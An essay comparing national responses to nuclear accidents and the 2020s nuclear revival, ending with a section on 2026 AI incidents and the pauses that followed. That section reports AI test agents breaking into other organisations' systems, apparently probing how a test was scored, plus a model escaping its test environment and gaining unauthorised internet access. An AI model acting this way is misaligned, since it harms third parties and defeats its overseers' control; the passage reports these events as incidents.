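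The earthquake and tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people. Radiation killed very few, if any, though in 2018 the Japanese government accepted that radiation had caused one worker's fatal lung cancer. The evacuation did much more harm than the radiation. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and some hospital patients died on the way to shelters or soon after they arrived. Officials in Fukushima prefecture have attributed about 2,300 deaths, mostly of old people, to the hardships that followed the disaster. Some of these people had fled the tsunami, so the nuclear accident didn't cause all of these deaths.

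Other nuclear plants on the same coast avoided a meltdown. Bratt (2012), in *The Global Political Aftershocks of the Fukushima-Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, points to Fukushima Daini, seven miles to the south, which the tsunami also damaged. He credits its newer design, but it also kept an outside power line, which probably mattered more. The accident therefore exposed a fault that engineers could look for and fix at other plants, so there were alternatives to closing every reactor.

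### Japan's shutdown

In June 2010 the Japanese government planned to raise the nuclear share of electricity from about 30% to 50% by 2030. After the accident, public opposition kept each reactor from restarting once it had stopped for the inspection required roughly every 13 months. The last of the country's 54 reactors went offline on 5 May 2012, although the government never passed a law to close them.

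Japan's government was divided. The prime minister, Naoto Kan, announced a phase-out of nuclear power in July 2011, but his chief cabinet secretary dismissed it as a "private view". Kan's successor, Yoshihiko Noda, also promised a phase-out but wanted to restart some reactors in the meantime. Two reactors at the Ohi plant ran from July 2012 until September 2013. Japan then had no nuclear electricity for almost two years.

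In September 2012 a new Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced an agency that had belonged to the ministry promoting nuclear power. The following July it issued stricter standards for tsunamis, earthquakes and backup power, and owners had to show that each reactor met them. The first reactor to restart under these rules did so in August 2015, and only nine had restarted by the end of 2020. Owners retired 21 of the 54 reactors, including all ten in Fukushima prefecture. Japan has since slowly gone back to favouring nuclear power.

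Japan imported oil and liquefied gas to replace the lost electricity. Bratt thought this could add as much as $30 billion a year to the country's energy costs. In 2011 Japan ran its first trade deficit in more than three decades. The government also told people to save power, so offices turned off air conditioning and factories moved shifts to nights and weekends.

The accident caused this shutdown. Japan had been planning to build reactors faster, and neither a fall in demand nor a rise in borrowing costs could explain why its whole fleet stopped within fourteen months.

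### Germany's second phase-out

Germany first decided to give up nuclear power in 2000, when Gerhard Schröder's government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities to close their plants, and in 2002 parliament passed a law that would have ended nuclear power by about 2022 (Foro Nuclear, *Germany's nuclear shutdown mistake*, 2025). Angela Merkel, a Christian Democrat, thought that wind and solar power could not meet demand in time, and in 2010 her government extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years.

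Three days after the earthquake in Japan, Merkel suspended the extension. She then took the seven oldest reactors offline for three months, and an eighth was already out of service. On 27 March the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had governed for almost six decades, to lead a German state for the first time. In June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to keep the eight reactors closed and to shut the other nine by the end of 2022. During the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government let the last three run a few months longer, until 15 April 2023.

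How much of this the accident caused depends on what would otherwise have happened. The accident brought some closures forward by only a few years compared with the 2002 law, and hardly changed the end date, but it took about twelve years off the average reactor's life compared with the 2010 extension. That extension was only months old, and the opposition parties wanted to reverse it, so it might not have survived the next change of government. The accident therefore probably removed a chance, though an uncertain one, that the reactors would run into the 2030s. Most estimates of the phase-out's cost assume the reactors would have kept running, so they include the cost of the closures Germany had already chosen before Fukushima.

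### Other governments and the IAEA

Bratt predicted in 2012 that Fukushima would reinforce existing political and economic conditions rather than transform the industry as Chernobyl had. Belgium fits this prediction well. It had adopted a nuclear phase-out, reversed it in 2009, and adopted it again after the accident, on condition that it could find enough affordable electricity elsewhere. China stopped approving new reactors while it reviewed their safety, but kept building the 26 already under construction. India, Russia and South Korea also continued their programmes. Japan is the main exception, because its government had been planning a large expansion.

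The international response was weaker than the two binding conventions of 1986. In June 2011 the head of the IAEA, Yukiya Amano, proposed that international experts check the safety of randomly chosen reactors, about one in ten over three years. Several governments objected. The nonbinding action plan that IAEA members endorsed that September only encouraged countries to invite such reviews. Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety so that old reactors would have to meet stricter design goals. In 2015 the convention's members settled for a declaration with no legal force.

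The IAEA was the same institution as in 1986, and nobody doubted where the fallout had come from. But most of the radioactive material fell on the Pacific or on Japan, so foreign governments had less reason to demand action from Tokyo. Governments had already made the easy agreements in 1986. Most of the remaining proposals would have let outsiders judge their reactors, which many governments still refused to accept.

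### More coal in Germany

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) is the best-known estimate of what the German closures cost. The main difficulty was working out what other power stations would have done if the reactors had stayed open. The economists trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of how much each plant generated under different conditions, then used it to predict each plant's output with and without the closed reactors. Coal plants and imports from neighbouring countries replaced most of the lost electricity.

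"The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out" estimates that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of this is the value of lives cut short by air pollution. The paper concludes that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

Newspapers often quote higher figures from the working paper, which the economists circulated two years before the journal accepted the final version. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reports these as 1,100 extra deaths a year and a total annual cost of $12.2 billion, including $8.7 billion from air pollution. The total was worth about €11 billion at the time, so a small part of the difference is due to the currency.

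A larger part probably comes from the value placed on a life. Dividing $8.7 billion by 1,100 deaths gives about $7.9 million each, within the range American agencies use. European governments often use about half as much. Halving the value would reduce the total to about €7 billion, which is within the published range. But a lower value of a life can't explain the bottom of that range, because the working paper's other costs alone come to about €3.1 billion. The economists must also have lowered some of those.

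German consumers also paid more for electricity. World Nuclear News reported in *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* that most of the companies whose plants stayed open earned higher profits as a result. These payments moved money from one group of Germans to another, so they matter for fairness but add little to the country's total cost.

*The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, an environmental group that campaigns for nuclear power, puts the toll at about 24,000 premature deaths by March 2026. The 2025 edition, which covered the years to 2023, estimated 19,200. WePlanet's method is much cruder than the economists'. It assumes that the reactors would have kept producing as much as in 2010, and that coal replaced 98% of the lost electricity. Brussels Signal's *Former German finance minister claims nuclear phase-out has not harmed the country* (2026) attributes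 the 19,200 figure to another organisation, the Anthropocene Institute, but the figures for deaths, mercury, cadmium and lead match WePlanet's, which suggests that both sets come from a single calculation.

### Cold homes in Japan

Japan burned more gas and oil than coal to replace its reactors, so air pollution was probably a smaller part of the harm. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) looks at electricity prices instead. Some of Japan's regional electricity companies had relied on reactors much more than others, so prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions and little in others. Where prices rose more, households used less electricity and more people died during very cold weather, when heating protects the old and the sick.

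In their 2019 discussion paper, the three economists attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to higher electricity prices in 21 large cities, which have a little over a quarter of Japan's population. They compared this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident. World Nuclear News reported the study under the headline *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*.

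That conclusion is shakier than the finding about cold weather. By the prefecture's count of about 2,300 deaths, the accident killed more people than higher prices did in the 21 cities. If the rest of the country was affected equally, higher prices would have killed about 4,600 people nationwide, again more than the accident did. But nobody measured deaths in the rest of the country, where winters, houses and heating fuels differ. The comparison also doesn't settle whether the shutdown was worthwhile, because the evacuation deaths had already happened and keeping the reactors closed could only prevent deaths in a future accident.

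### Where the German closures break even

A simple calculation shows how likely an accident would have to be for the German closures to have saved lives. It starts with WePlanet's assumptions because they are easy to follow, then relaxes them.

WePlanet's *Graveyard silence or calm before the storm?* puts the electricity lost from 2011 to 2023 at about 800 terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, and German reactors generated 133 TWh in 2010. Dividing 19,200 deaths by 800 TWh gives 24 deaths per TWh of coal power, nearly all from air pollution. If nuclear power causes 0.1 deaths per TWh when there is no major accident, mostly in mining and construction, then the closures caused 800 × (24 − 0.1), or about 19,100, additional deaths.

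Estimating how many lives the closures saved requires converting the 800 TWh into reactor-years. Germany's 17 reactors generated an average of 7.8 TWh each in 2010, so 800 TWh is about 102 reactor-years of output. The number of deaths avoided is 102 × *p* × *D*, where *p* is the chance of a severe accident per reactor-year and *D* is the number of people it kills. For an accident like Fukushima, the table uses a *D* of 2,300, nearly all from the evacuation. For one like Chernobyl, it uses 25,000, which is half of the 50,000 cancers in the earlier calculation, because half are fatal.

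| Chance of a severe accident per reactor-year | Accidents expected in 102 reactor-years | Deaths avoided, Fukushima scale | Deaths avoided, Chernobyl scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 23 | 255 |
| 1 in 3,600 | 0.03 | 65 | 710 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 | 235 | 2,550 |
| 1 in 133 | 0.77 | 1,800 | 19,000 |
| 1 in 12 | 8.5 | 20,000 | 210,000 |

The closures would have prevented as many deaths as they caused if reactors had one major accident about every 133 reactor-years and every accident were as bad as Chernobyl. If every accident were like Fukushima, the rate would have to be about one every 12 reactor-years. The historical rate is far lower, at about one every 3,600. By March 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and four had melted down and released large amounts of radioactive material, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. At this rate, and with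 deaths on the scale of Chernobyl, the closures caused about 27 times as many deaths as they prevented.

Weaker assumptions about coal lower the break-even point but still leave it above the historical rate. In *Health Impacts of Germany’s Proposed Coal Power Plant Emissions Limits*, CREA, a research group that studies air pollution, projects 26,000 deaths from German coal plants between 2022 and 2038. If the plants' output falls steadily from about 180 TWh a year to zero over that period, this is about 17 deaths per TWh instead of 24. If coal replaced only half of the lost electricity and clean sources replaced the rest, the break-even point at 24 deaths per TWh would be about 1 in 270, still about 13 times the historical rate. CREA also found that the best available filters on plants allowed to run after 2030 would prevent 65% of the projected deaths. Germany could therefore have made its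 phase-out much less deadly by cleaning up its coal plants first.

The same calculation is less one-sided for Japan. The shutdown lost roughly 165 reactor-years of operation between 2011 and 2014. Using the 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities and 2,300 deaths per accident, it would have prevented as many deaths as it caused if the risk of an accident was about 1 in 300 per reactor-year. Japanese reactors had run for about 1,500 reactor-years before they had an accident of this kind. At that rate, the shutdown still caused about five times as many deaths as it prevented on this estimate, or more if deaths outside those cities are included. But in the spring of 2011 nobody knew how many other plants had been built for waves that were too small. The risk at those plants could have been many times the average, which is a good reason to stop and check them, but a much weaker reason to keep a reactor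 closed for years after engineers have checked it.

### The case for the closures

Defenders of the German phase-out reject judging it by average deaths. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Clear Benefits of Phasing Out Nuclear Power*, the minister who ordered the dismantling of the Brokdorf plant describes the phase-out as part of a growing understanding of the limits of human control over dangerous technologies. An average based on two accidents is uncertain. The true rate could easily be three times as high, and the next accident could be upwind of a large city. But at the historical rate, an accident would have to kill about 670,000 people for the closures to prevent as many deaths as they caused. At three times that rate, it would still have to kill more than 220,000.

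Accidents also do harm that death counts leave out. The Japanese government did not lift evacuation orders for most of Iitate, Tomioka and Namie until 2017, and many residents never returned. Money is a better measure of this kind of loss. In 2016 the government put the cost of compensation, clean-up and dismantling at ¥21.5 trillion, then about €176 billion. If Germany closed nine reactors, each with a 1 in 3,600 chance of a severe accident per year, the closures would prevent one such accident every 400 years on average. To justify the closures' cost, which Jarvis and colleagues estimate at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, that accident would have to cost between €1.2 trillion and €3.2 trillion, or about 7 to 18 times the Japanese figure. Germany is densely populated, so a worse accident than Fukushima is possible there. Still, the closures come close to breaking even only if we assume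 both a much larger disaster than Japan's and the lowest estimate of their cost.

Waste is a weaker argument for closing reactors early. Germany still has no permanent store for its most dangerous waste, and running the plants longer would have produced more of it. But it has to build a store for the waste from earlier decades anyway, and making that store somewhat larger would add far less than the cost of building one from scratch.

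The argument from public consent is harder to answer with numbers. Most Germans wanted to give up nuclear power, and parliament agreed by a very large majority. People may reasonably refuse a risk they find intolerable even when experts call it small. But consent means less if voters don't know what the alternative does to them, and the economists found that the public poorly understood how much harm air pollution does. Coal smoke also crosses borders, so some of the people it harmed had no vote in Germany.

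The best practical argument for the phase-out is that it helped renewable energy grow. German renewable output rose from about 105 TWh in 2010 to about 285 TWh in 2024, more than the reactors had ever produced, and coal use fell over the same period. The decision to close the reactors may have reassured investors that the market would have room for wind and solar power. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, calls the growth of renewables impressive, though he notes that Germany still imported large amounts of fossil fuels when Russia invaded Ukraine.

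But new wind farms could have replaced coal instead of reactors. Coal still produced 97 TWh in 2024, less than the 133 TWh that the reactors had supplied in 2010, so Germany might have had almost no coal power left if it had kept the reactors. The phase-out would have made up for the lost reactors by 2024 only if it had caused about three quarters of the growth in renewables since 2010, which seems unlikely. The subsidies that drove much of that growth dated from 2000, and renewables also grew quickly in countries with no reactors to close. The utilities had also agreed to pay into a renewable energy fund in return for the 2010 extension, so Germany already had a way to use its old reactors to help pay for their replacements.

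## How lasting the halt was: France, Sweden, Italy and the revival of the 2020s

Germany closed its reactors after the Fukushima accident in Japan, while neighboring France kept nearly all of its own. Governments had responded just as differently to earlier accidents. France was still building reactors in the late 1980s, Sweden promised a phase-out that it never finished, and Italy gave up nuclear power altogether. The alternatives available to each country probably explain more of these differences than public fear does. Most of the legal limits on nuclear power have since gone, but countries have been much slower to regain the ability to build reactors on time and at a tolerable price.

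### France kept building, then had enough

In 1973 France generated about two fifths of its electricity from oil, almost all of which was imported. The country had little gas, and its coal mines were in decline. After the price of oil quadrupled that winter, the government decided that nearly every new power station should be nuclear. Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced the programme in March 1974 without asking parliament to vote on it.

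A single state company, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered the reactors, ran them and sold the power. It could borrow on the state's credit, so it kept building at interest rates that were ruining American projects. It also bought long series of nearly identical reactors from one manufacturer, Framatome, so crews could apply what they had learned on one reactor to the next.

France did have an anti-nuclear movement. A demonstrator died in a clash with police at the Creys-Malville reactor site in 1977, and in 1981 the new Socialist president, François Mitterrand, cancelled a plant at Plogoff in Brittany after years of local resistance. But opponents had few ways to stop a project. The Communist Party and the main union at EDF favoured reactors, and the national government issued the licences. No local authority could hold up a finished plant the way the county did at Shoreham.

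France began building about 24 reactors between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, while American utilities ordered none. But French construction starts were slowing during that period, from about 13 between April 1979 and the end of 1980 to five from 1983 to 1985. After Chernobyl, France started two more, in 1988 and 1991, and then none until 2007.

France's halt seems to have come from overcapacity rather than fear of accidents. EDF had expected demand for electricity to keep doubling every decade, as American utilities had. When it grew more slowly, the company had more reactors than it needed and sold the surplus electricity abroad. The most committed nuclear country in Europe therefore stopped starting reactors within a few years of its more frightened neighbours, so Chernobyl alone probably doesn't explain the European slowdown.

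Fukushima later had some effect on French policy. A 2015 law aimed to cut the nuclear share of electricity from about 75% to 50%, and EDF closed two old reactors at Fessenheim in 2020. Parliament dropped the target in 2023, a year after President Macron announced plans for six new reactors.

### South Korea and China

South Korea had six reactors on the grid when Chernobyl exploded, and 26 by 2024. Like France, it had almost no fuel of its own, a state utility and a preference for repeating one design, and it usually finished a reactor in five or six years. It started building no reactors between mid-1983 and the end of 1989, but that gap began before Chernobyl. Its political halt came in 2017, when President Moon Jae-in promised a slow phase-out after Fukushima, a scandal over forged safety certificates and an earthquake near several plants. His successor abandoned the phase-out in 2022.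 Two reactors under construction in those years took about ten years each.

China had only just begun building its first power reactor in 1986. It had 13 running at the end of 2010 and now has about 60, with more than 30 under construction. It builds familiar designs in five to seven years. It paused approvals after Fukushima until late 2012 and has still not started a reactor at any inland site, so even China accepted some lasting restraint. But it has approved about ten reactors a year since 2022, and work on a third unit at Taishan began in November 2026, according to a headline beside World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Unlike France after 1985, China has fast-growing demand for electricity. Its use has more than doubled since 2010, and reactors still supply only about 5% of it.

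### Why Sweden acted after the distant accident

Olof Palme, who led Sweden's Social Democrats in opposition, had long supported nuclear power and opposed a referendum on it. On 4 April 1979, a week after Three Mile Island, he came out in favour of one, and the other parties agreed within hours. The researcher Löfstedt, quoted in *April 4, 1979* (2026) on the history blog All Our Yesterdays, attributes Palme's change to fear of losing anti-nuclear voters to the Centre Party in that September's election.

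Nohrstedt, who also led the comparison of disaster policy in 85 countries, used this episode to test whether policies change after a shock because politicians learn about the danger or because they protect their own interests. He found that short-term political interests were important and learning was less prominent. According to Csereklyei's summary of his work, he also concluded that Sweden would not have held a referendum without the accident. The accident therefore led to the referendum, but it did so through politicians' concern about the coming election, as Swedes had learned little about their own reactors in a week.

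Sweden's March 1980 vote on nuclear power offered three options, and none allowed more than the twelve reactors the country was already running or building. Two options, which together won 58%, would finish all twelve and close them gradually. The third, which won 39%, would have closed the working reactors within ten years. Parliament then set 2010 as the end date. Sweden had six working reactors when it voted and twelve by 1985.

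Chernobyl was much closer and dropped fallout on Sweden. Mehic (2023), in *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents*, found that opposition to nuclear power rose in the areas with the most fallout, mainly among people who followed local media closely. Yet the government did not bring the end date forward, despite what Csereklyei calls immense public pressure.

Nohrstedt's emphasis on interests fits this well. In 1986 the Social Democrats were in office, the next election was two years away, and a phase-out was already official policy, so they had little to gain from promising it again. But a phase-out had also become harder, because reactors now supplied about half of Swedish electricity, up from less than a quarter in 1979. Either explanation could account for the inaction, and one country's history isn't enough to separate them. In 1988 parliament set dates for closing two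 reactors in the mid-1990s, but it dropped those dates three years later.

Sweden has since closed six reactors. The two at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, closed for political reasons in 1999 and 2005. Owners shut the other four between 2015 and 2020, mostly because the reactors were losing money. The remaining six produce about 30% of the country's electricity. *The Will of the People?*, a study of Swedish nuclear policy, notes that most parties have switched sides and attributes the reversals to party competition and changes of government. For instance, parliament allowed new reactors in 2010, and a government that included the Greens turned against them in 2014.

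### Why Italy closed every plant

Italians voted in a referendum on nuclear power on 8 and 9 November 1987. The questions dealt with the rules for choosing sites, payments to local authorities, and whether the state utility could join nuclear projects abroad. L'Unione Sarda's *La nuova vita del nucleare dopo quarant’anni di esilio* explains that none of them directly asked whether to close the country's reactors, though accounts usually say that Italians voted to do so. Of the four plants, Garigliano had stopped in 1978, well before Chernobyl, Caorso and Latina had been off since the autumn of 1986, and Trino stopped in 1987. Governments read the result as a rejection of nuclear power, kept the plants shut and gave up two large reactors under construction at Montalto di Castro.

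Italy could manage without nuclear power more easily than Sweden could. Its reactors had supplied less than 5% of its electricity, compared with about half in Sweden, and its neighbours had power to sell. Italy became one of Europe's largest buyers of electricity from foreign reactors, as Zampano (2026) reports for the Associated Press in *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy*. Some of the risk that Italian voters had refused therefore moved to France, only a little farther away.

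The Italian halt was also the more durable of the two. Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to revive nuclear power in the late 2000s, but voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after Fukushima.

### New policy in Rome, Stockholm and Tokyo

On 23 September 2026 the Italian Senate approved a return to nuclear power by 81 votes to 51. The law took effect on 15 October. It gives the government twelve months to write rules on licensing, safety, sites and waste, but does not itself authorise any construction. In early December the energy minister told parliament that the main drafts were nearly ready, according to Alto Adige's *Nucleare*. Under Italy's climate plan, reactors would supply 11% to 22% of electricity by 2050.

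Public support in Italy is thin. The Straits Times' *Italian Parliament backs Meloni's plan to restart nuclear power* cites a June poll in which 51% favoured a restart but most people opposed a plant near their homes. Another poll that month put support at about 55%, highest among people too young to remember Chernobyl. Italy still has no permanent store for waste from its first reactors.

Sweden has gone further. In June 2026 its parliament opened more of the coast to reactors, and the government decided to take a 60% stake in Videberg Kraft, which plans three Rolls-Royce small modular reactors near the existing Ringhals plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (2026). Small modular reactors are meant to be built largely in factories. Realtid's *Regeringen föll* (2026) reports that an official inquiry estimated the cost of a new-reactor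 programme at about 400 billion kronor, three quarters of it in state loans. The European Commission must still approve the aid, and the Swedish government expects a decision in autumn 2027.

Sweden's governing parties lost their majority in the September 2026 election, but the minority coalition that followed says the planned nuclear expansion will continue, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Ny regering, ny klimatpolitik*. The coalition includes the Centre Party, whose opposition to reactors had pushed Palme into the referendum in 1979. The Social Democrats don't want to stop the project either, though they want a broad agreement on energy before anyone commits the money.

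Japan's revival consists mostly of reactors it already had. By early 2026, owners had restarted 15 of the 33 reactors they had not retired. One of these, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, belongs to TEPCO, which had run no reactor since March 2012. Japan's 2025 energy plan dropped the aim of relying on nuclear power as little as possible and set a target of about 20% of electricity by 2040, still well below the share before the Fukushima accident.

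So the halt was not legally permanent, but it has lasted in the sense that nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from over 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9% in 2024. Reactors still produced slightly more electricity in 2024 than in any earlier year.

### American licensing and three restarts

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which lowers fees for developers of new reactor designs and directs the NRC to license them more efficiently. President Trump went much further in May 2025 with four executive orders. They call for ten large reactors to be under construction by 2030 and for nuclear capacity to quadruple by 2050, and they require the NRC to decide on an application for a new reactor within 18 months.

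The revival's nearest-term results are restarts of closed plants. Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*, says three of them follow the same federal approach.

| Plant | Closed | Capacity (MW) | Main buyer of the power | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 2022 | 805 | Two rural cooperatives | By March 2027 |
| Three Mile Island Unit 1, Pennsylvania | 2019 | 835 | Microsoft | 2027 |
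| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 2020 | 615 | Google | 2029 |

Palisades is the furthest along. On 30 November 2026 its owner, Holtec, announced that all the fuel was in place and the reactor vessel closed, but the reactor still had to pass tests before it could start. No American plant has come back from decommissioning before. Three Mile Island Unit 1, the reactor that did not melt, is now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. Its owner and NRC staff expected approvals around May 2027, according to WPSU's *Three Mile Island reactor restart progresses through environmental review, public comments* (2026).

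These restarts are weaker evidence of fading fear than they seem. The owners had closed all three plants mainly because cheap gas made them unprofitable, so higher electricity prices and federal loans could bring them back without any change in public opinion. Still, the name Three Mile Island now arouses strikingly little resistance. About 20 members of the public came to a July 2026 hearing on the restart. Those who spoke against it were all older, and most mentioned living through the accident. One small meeting proves little, but together with the Italian poll it suggests that some of the fear was particular to one generation and will disappear with it.

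### How much of the revival AI explains

Demand from AI data centres matters most in the United States. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy all the output of Three Mile Island Unit 1 for 20 years (The Daily Upside, *Regulator Helps Constellation Energy Fast-Track Three Mile Island Revival*). Without that contract, the owner would have had little reason to reopen a plant that had been losing money. Microsoft and Google have contracts for up to 1,450 of the 2,255 megawatts in the table, just under two thirds. Their demand also helps justify federal support, including a $1 billion loan for Three Mile Island (Fox Business, *Energy secretary says grid must be built for ‘peak demand’*).

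The rest of the revival has other causes. Holtec announced its plan for Palisades in 2022, before the boom in generative AI, and WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026) confirms that the two cooperatives will take all of its power. The Italian government mentions data centres but puts more weight on energy prices, climate targets and, since Russia invaded Ukraine, dependence on imports. Sweden wants fossil-free power for industry and transport, and China was building quickly long before AI's electricity demand became a concern. If AI companies cut their spending, some American contracts would be at risk, but most reactors under construction worldwide would not.

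### Vogtle and the lost ability to build

Units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were the first reactors that American utilities both started and finished after the thirty-year gap, and they became the standard example of what the country had forgotten about building reactors. The owners expected to finish them in 2016 and 2017 for about $14 billion, but finished in 2023 and 2024 after spending about $35 billion.

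Most of the problems came from inexperience. Westinghouse had not finished the detailed design when construction began. The project relied on large modules from a factory in Louisiana that had never made them before, and they arrived late and often needed repair. Crews had to redo faulty work, and many workers had never been on a nuclear site. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, and the owners of two identical reactors in South Carolina abandoned them after spending about $9 billion.

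Many suppliers had gone as well. American companies held roughly 900 of the certificates needed to make nuclear-grade parts in the 1980s, but only about 200 by 2008. Doosan, a South Korean company, made Vogtle's reactor vessels. It had the equipment and experience because South Korea had kept ordering reactors.

Other new reactors give some idea of how much the gap mattered.

| Reactor | Design | Construction began | First electricity | Years |
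|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | EPR | 2005 | 2022 | 17 |
| Flamanville 3, France | EPR | 2007 | 2024 | 17 |
| Taishan 1, China | EPR | 2009 | 2018 | 9 |
| Vogtle 3, United States | AP1000 | 2013 | 2023 | 10 |
| Sanmen 1, China | AP1000 | 2009 | 2018 | 9 |

China built the EPR, a French and German design, in about half the time the two European countries took. It built Westinghouse's AP1000 only about a year faster than the United States, though this comparison understates how long Vogtle took, because preparatory work there had begun several years before 2013. China also needed nine years for designs it had not built before, several years more than it takes for familiar ones. So some of Vogtle's delay came from the design being new, and even an experienced industry would have faced it.

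Flamanville shows that an industry can lose its skill without a ban or an accident at home. France went 16 years without starting to build a reactor because it had enough power, and the next one took 17 years to build and cost about four times the first estimate. A long gap in work destroys the skill, whatever causes the gap. In the United States, the gap began when orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident was only partly responsible for the delays and cost overruns at Vogtle.

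Builders regain some of the skill with practice. The Energy Department estimates that Unit 4 at Vogtle cost about a fifth less than Unit 3. But the owners had no third reactor to build, and thousands of trained workers went elsewhere. Few other utilities wanted to build next at about $16 million per megawatt. Small reactors may be similarly expensive. Zampano cites estimates for Italy of €3 billion to €6 billion for 300 megawatts, or €10 million to €20 million per megawatt.

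### The objection that safety rules are going too far

Guerra and Khlaaf, safety engineers writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that AI companies' hurry is weakening nuclear safety. They object most to the executive order on the NRC, which calls for the agency to reconsider two principles of radiation protection. One is the assumption that every dose, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer. The other is that operators should keep doses as low as they reasonably can, even below the legal limit. Guerra and Khlaaf say nobody has a tested replacement for either.

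Guerra and Khlaaf also think the NRC is losing its independence. Trump dismissed one of its commissioners in June 2025, which no president had done before. Technology companies are investing in the nuclear firms whose power they plan to buy, which may discourage those firms from slowing down when something looks wrong. Some companies also want language models to draft licensing documents, and Guerra and Khlaaf fear that a small error in these documents could be catastrophic.

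The proportional-risk assumption is open to doubt because harm from very low doses is too small to measure, but changing it might save little money. Vogtle's owners applied for their licence in 2008 and received it in 2012, and most of the extra $21 billion came afterwards, from unfinished drawings and faulty work. Regulation also added to the extra cost, because a rule on aircraft crashes forced Westinghouse to redesign part of the building, and changes during construction needed NRC approval. An 18-month deadline for the licence would have solved neither problem.

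Nobody can yet show that the new policy has made an American reactor less safe, and the early signs are mixed. An NRC official told the Three Mile Island hearing that his agency was "a leaner organization for sure" but could carry out every inspection, while a retired state radiation official said federal staffing worried him. At Palisades, inspectors found the safety culture generally sound in the autumn of 2026. But they also found that some employees in purchasing and quality assurance held back concerns for fear of retaliation, according to UA.News' *US energy secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*. The inspectors were still finding such problems and writing to the owner about them, as a regulator should when it is under pressure to approve a symbolic project.

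Guerra and Khlaaf warn that an accident at a rushed plant could turn the public against nuclear power irreversibly. Italy's return after 39 years suggests that "irreversibly" is too strong. But the industry needed a decade to relearn how to build two reactors, and it could not easily survive another gap as long as Italy's.

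## The AI incidents of 2026 and the restraint that followed

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had accidents in which AI systems they were testing broke into other organisations' computers. Both companies paused some of their work, though only for days or weeks, and no law required them to. Six firms signed a voluntary accord, and the United States and China agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

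### The break-ins

An AI agent is a model that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI had not intended the attack, so it was an accident, as a nuclear meltdown is.

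Other disclosures followed. On 30 July Anthropic said that three of its Claude models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI later said that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

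The known harm was small compared with that of any reactor accident except perhaps Three Mile Island. But the incidents were warning shots in the broad sense, because they made it much easier to believe that an AI agent could damage something important without anyone planning it.

### What the companies stopped doing

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the pause to an unreleased model's escape from its test environment and reported that the company was moving resources into safety. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and had held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused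 its riskier training for several weeks.

In September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI then paused training and much internal use of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. At the end of the month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do.

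The table lists these limits beside the promises and agreements of the same weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Who accepted it | Duration | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August (announced) | Pause in some training for release | OpenAI | Two weeks | OpenAI's word |
| 31 August (announced) | Halt to outside hacking tests, pause in riskier training | Anthropic | Several weeks | Anthropic's word |
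| 12 September | Promise to host outside evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Open-ended | The evaluators' findings |
| 20 September | Pause in training and much internal use of the strongest models | OpenAI | 11 days | OpenAI's word |
| 25 September | Plan for an incident channel | The United States and China | Open-ended | Whether each side uses it |
| 28 September (reported) | No October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Open-ended | Whether customers can use the model |
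| 29 September | White House accord | Six companies | Open-ended | Outside auditors |

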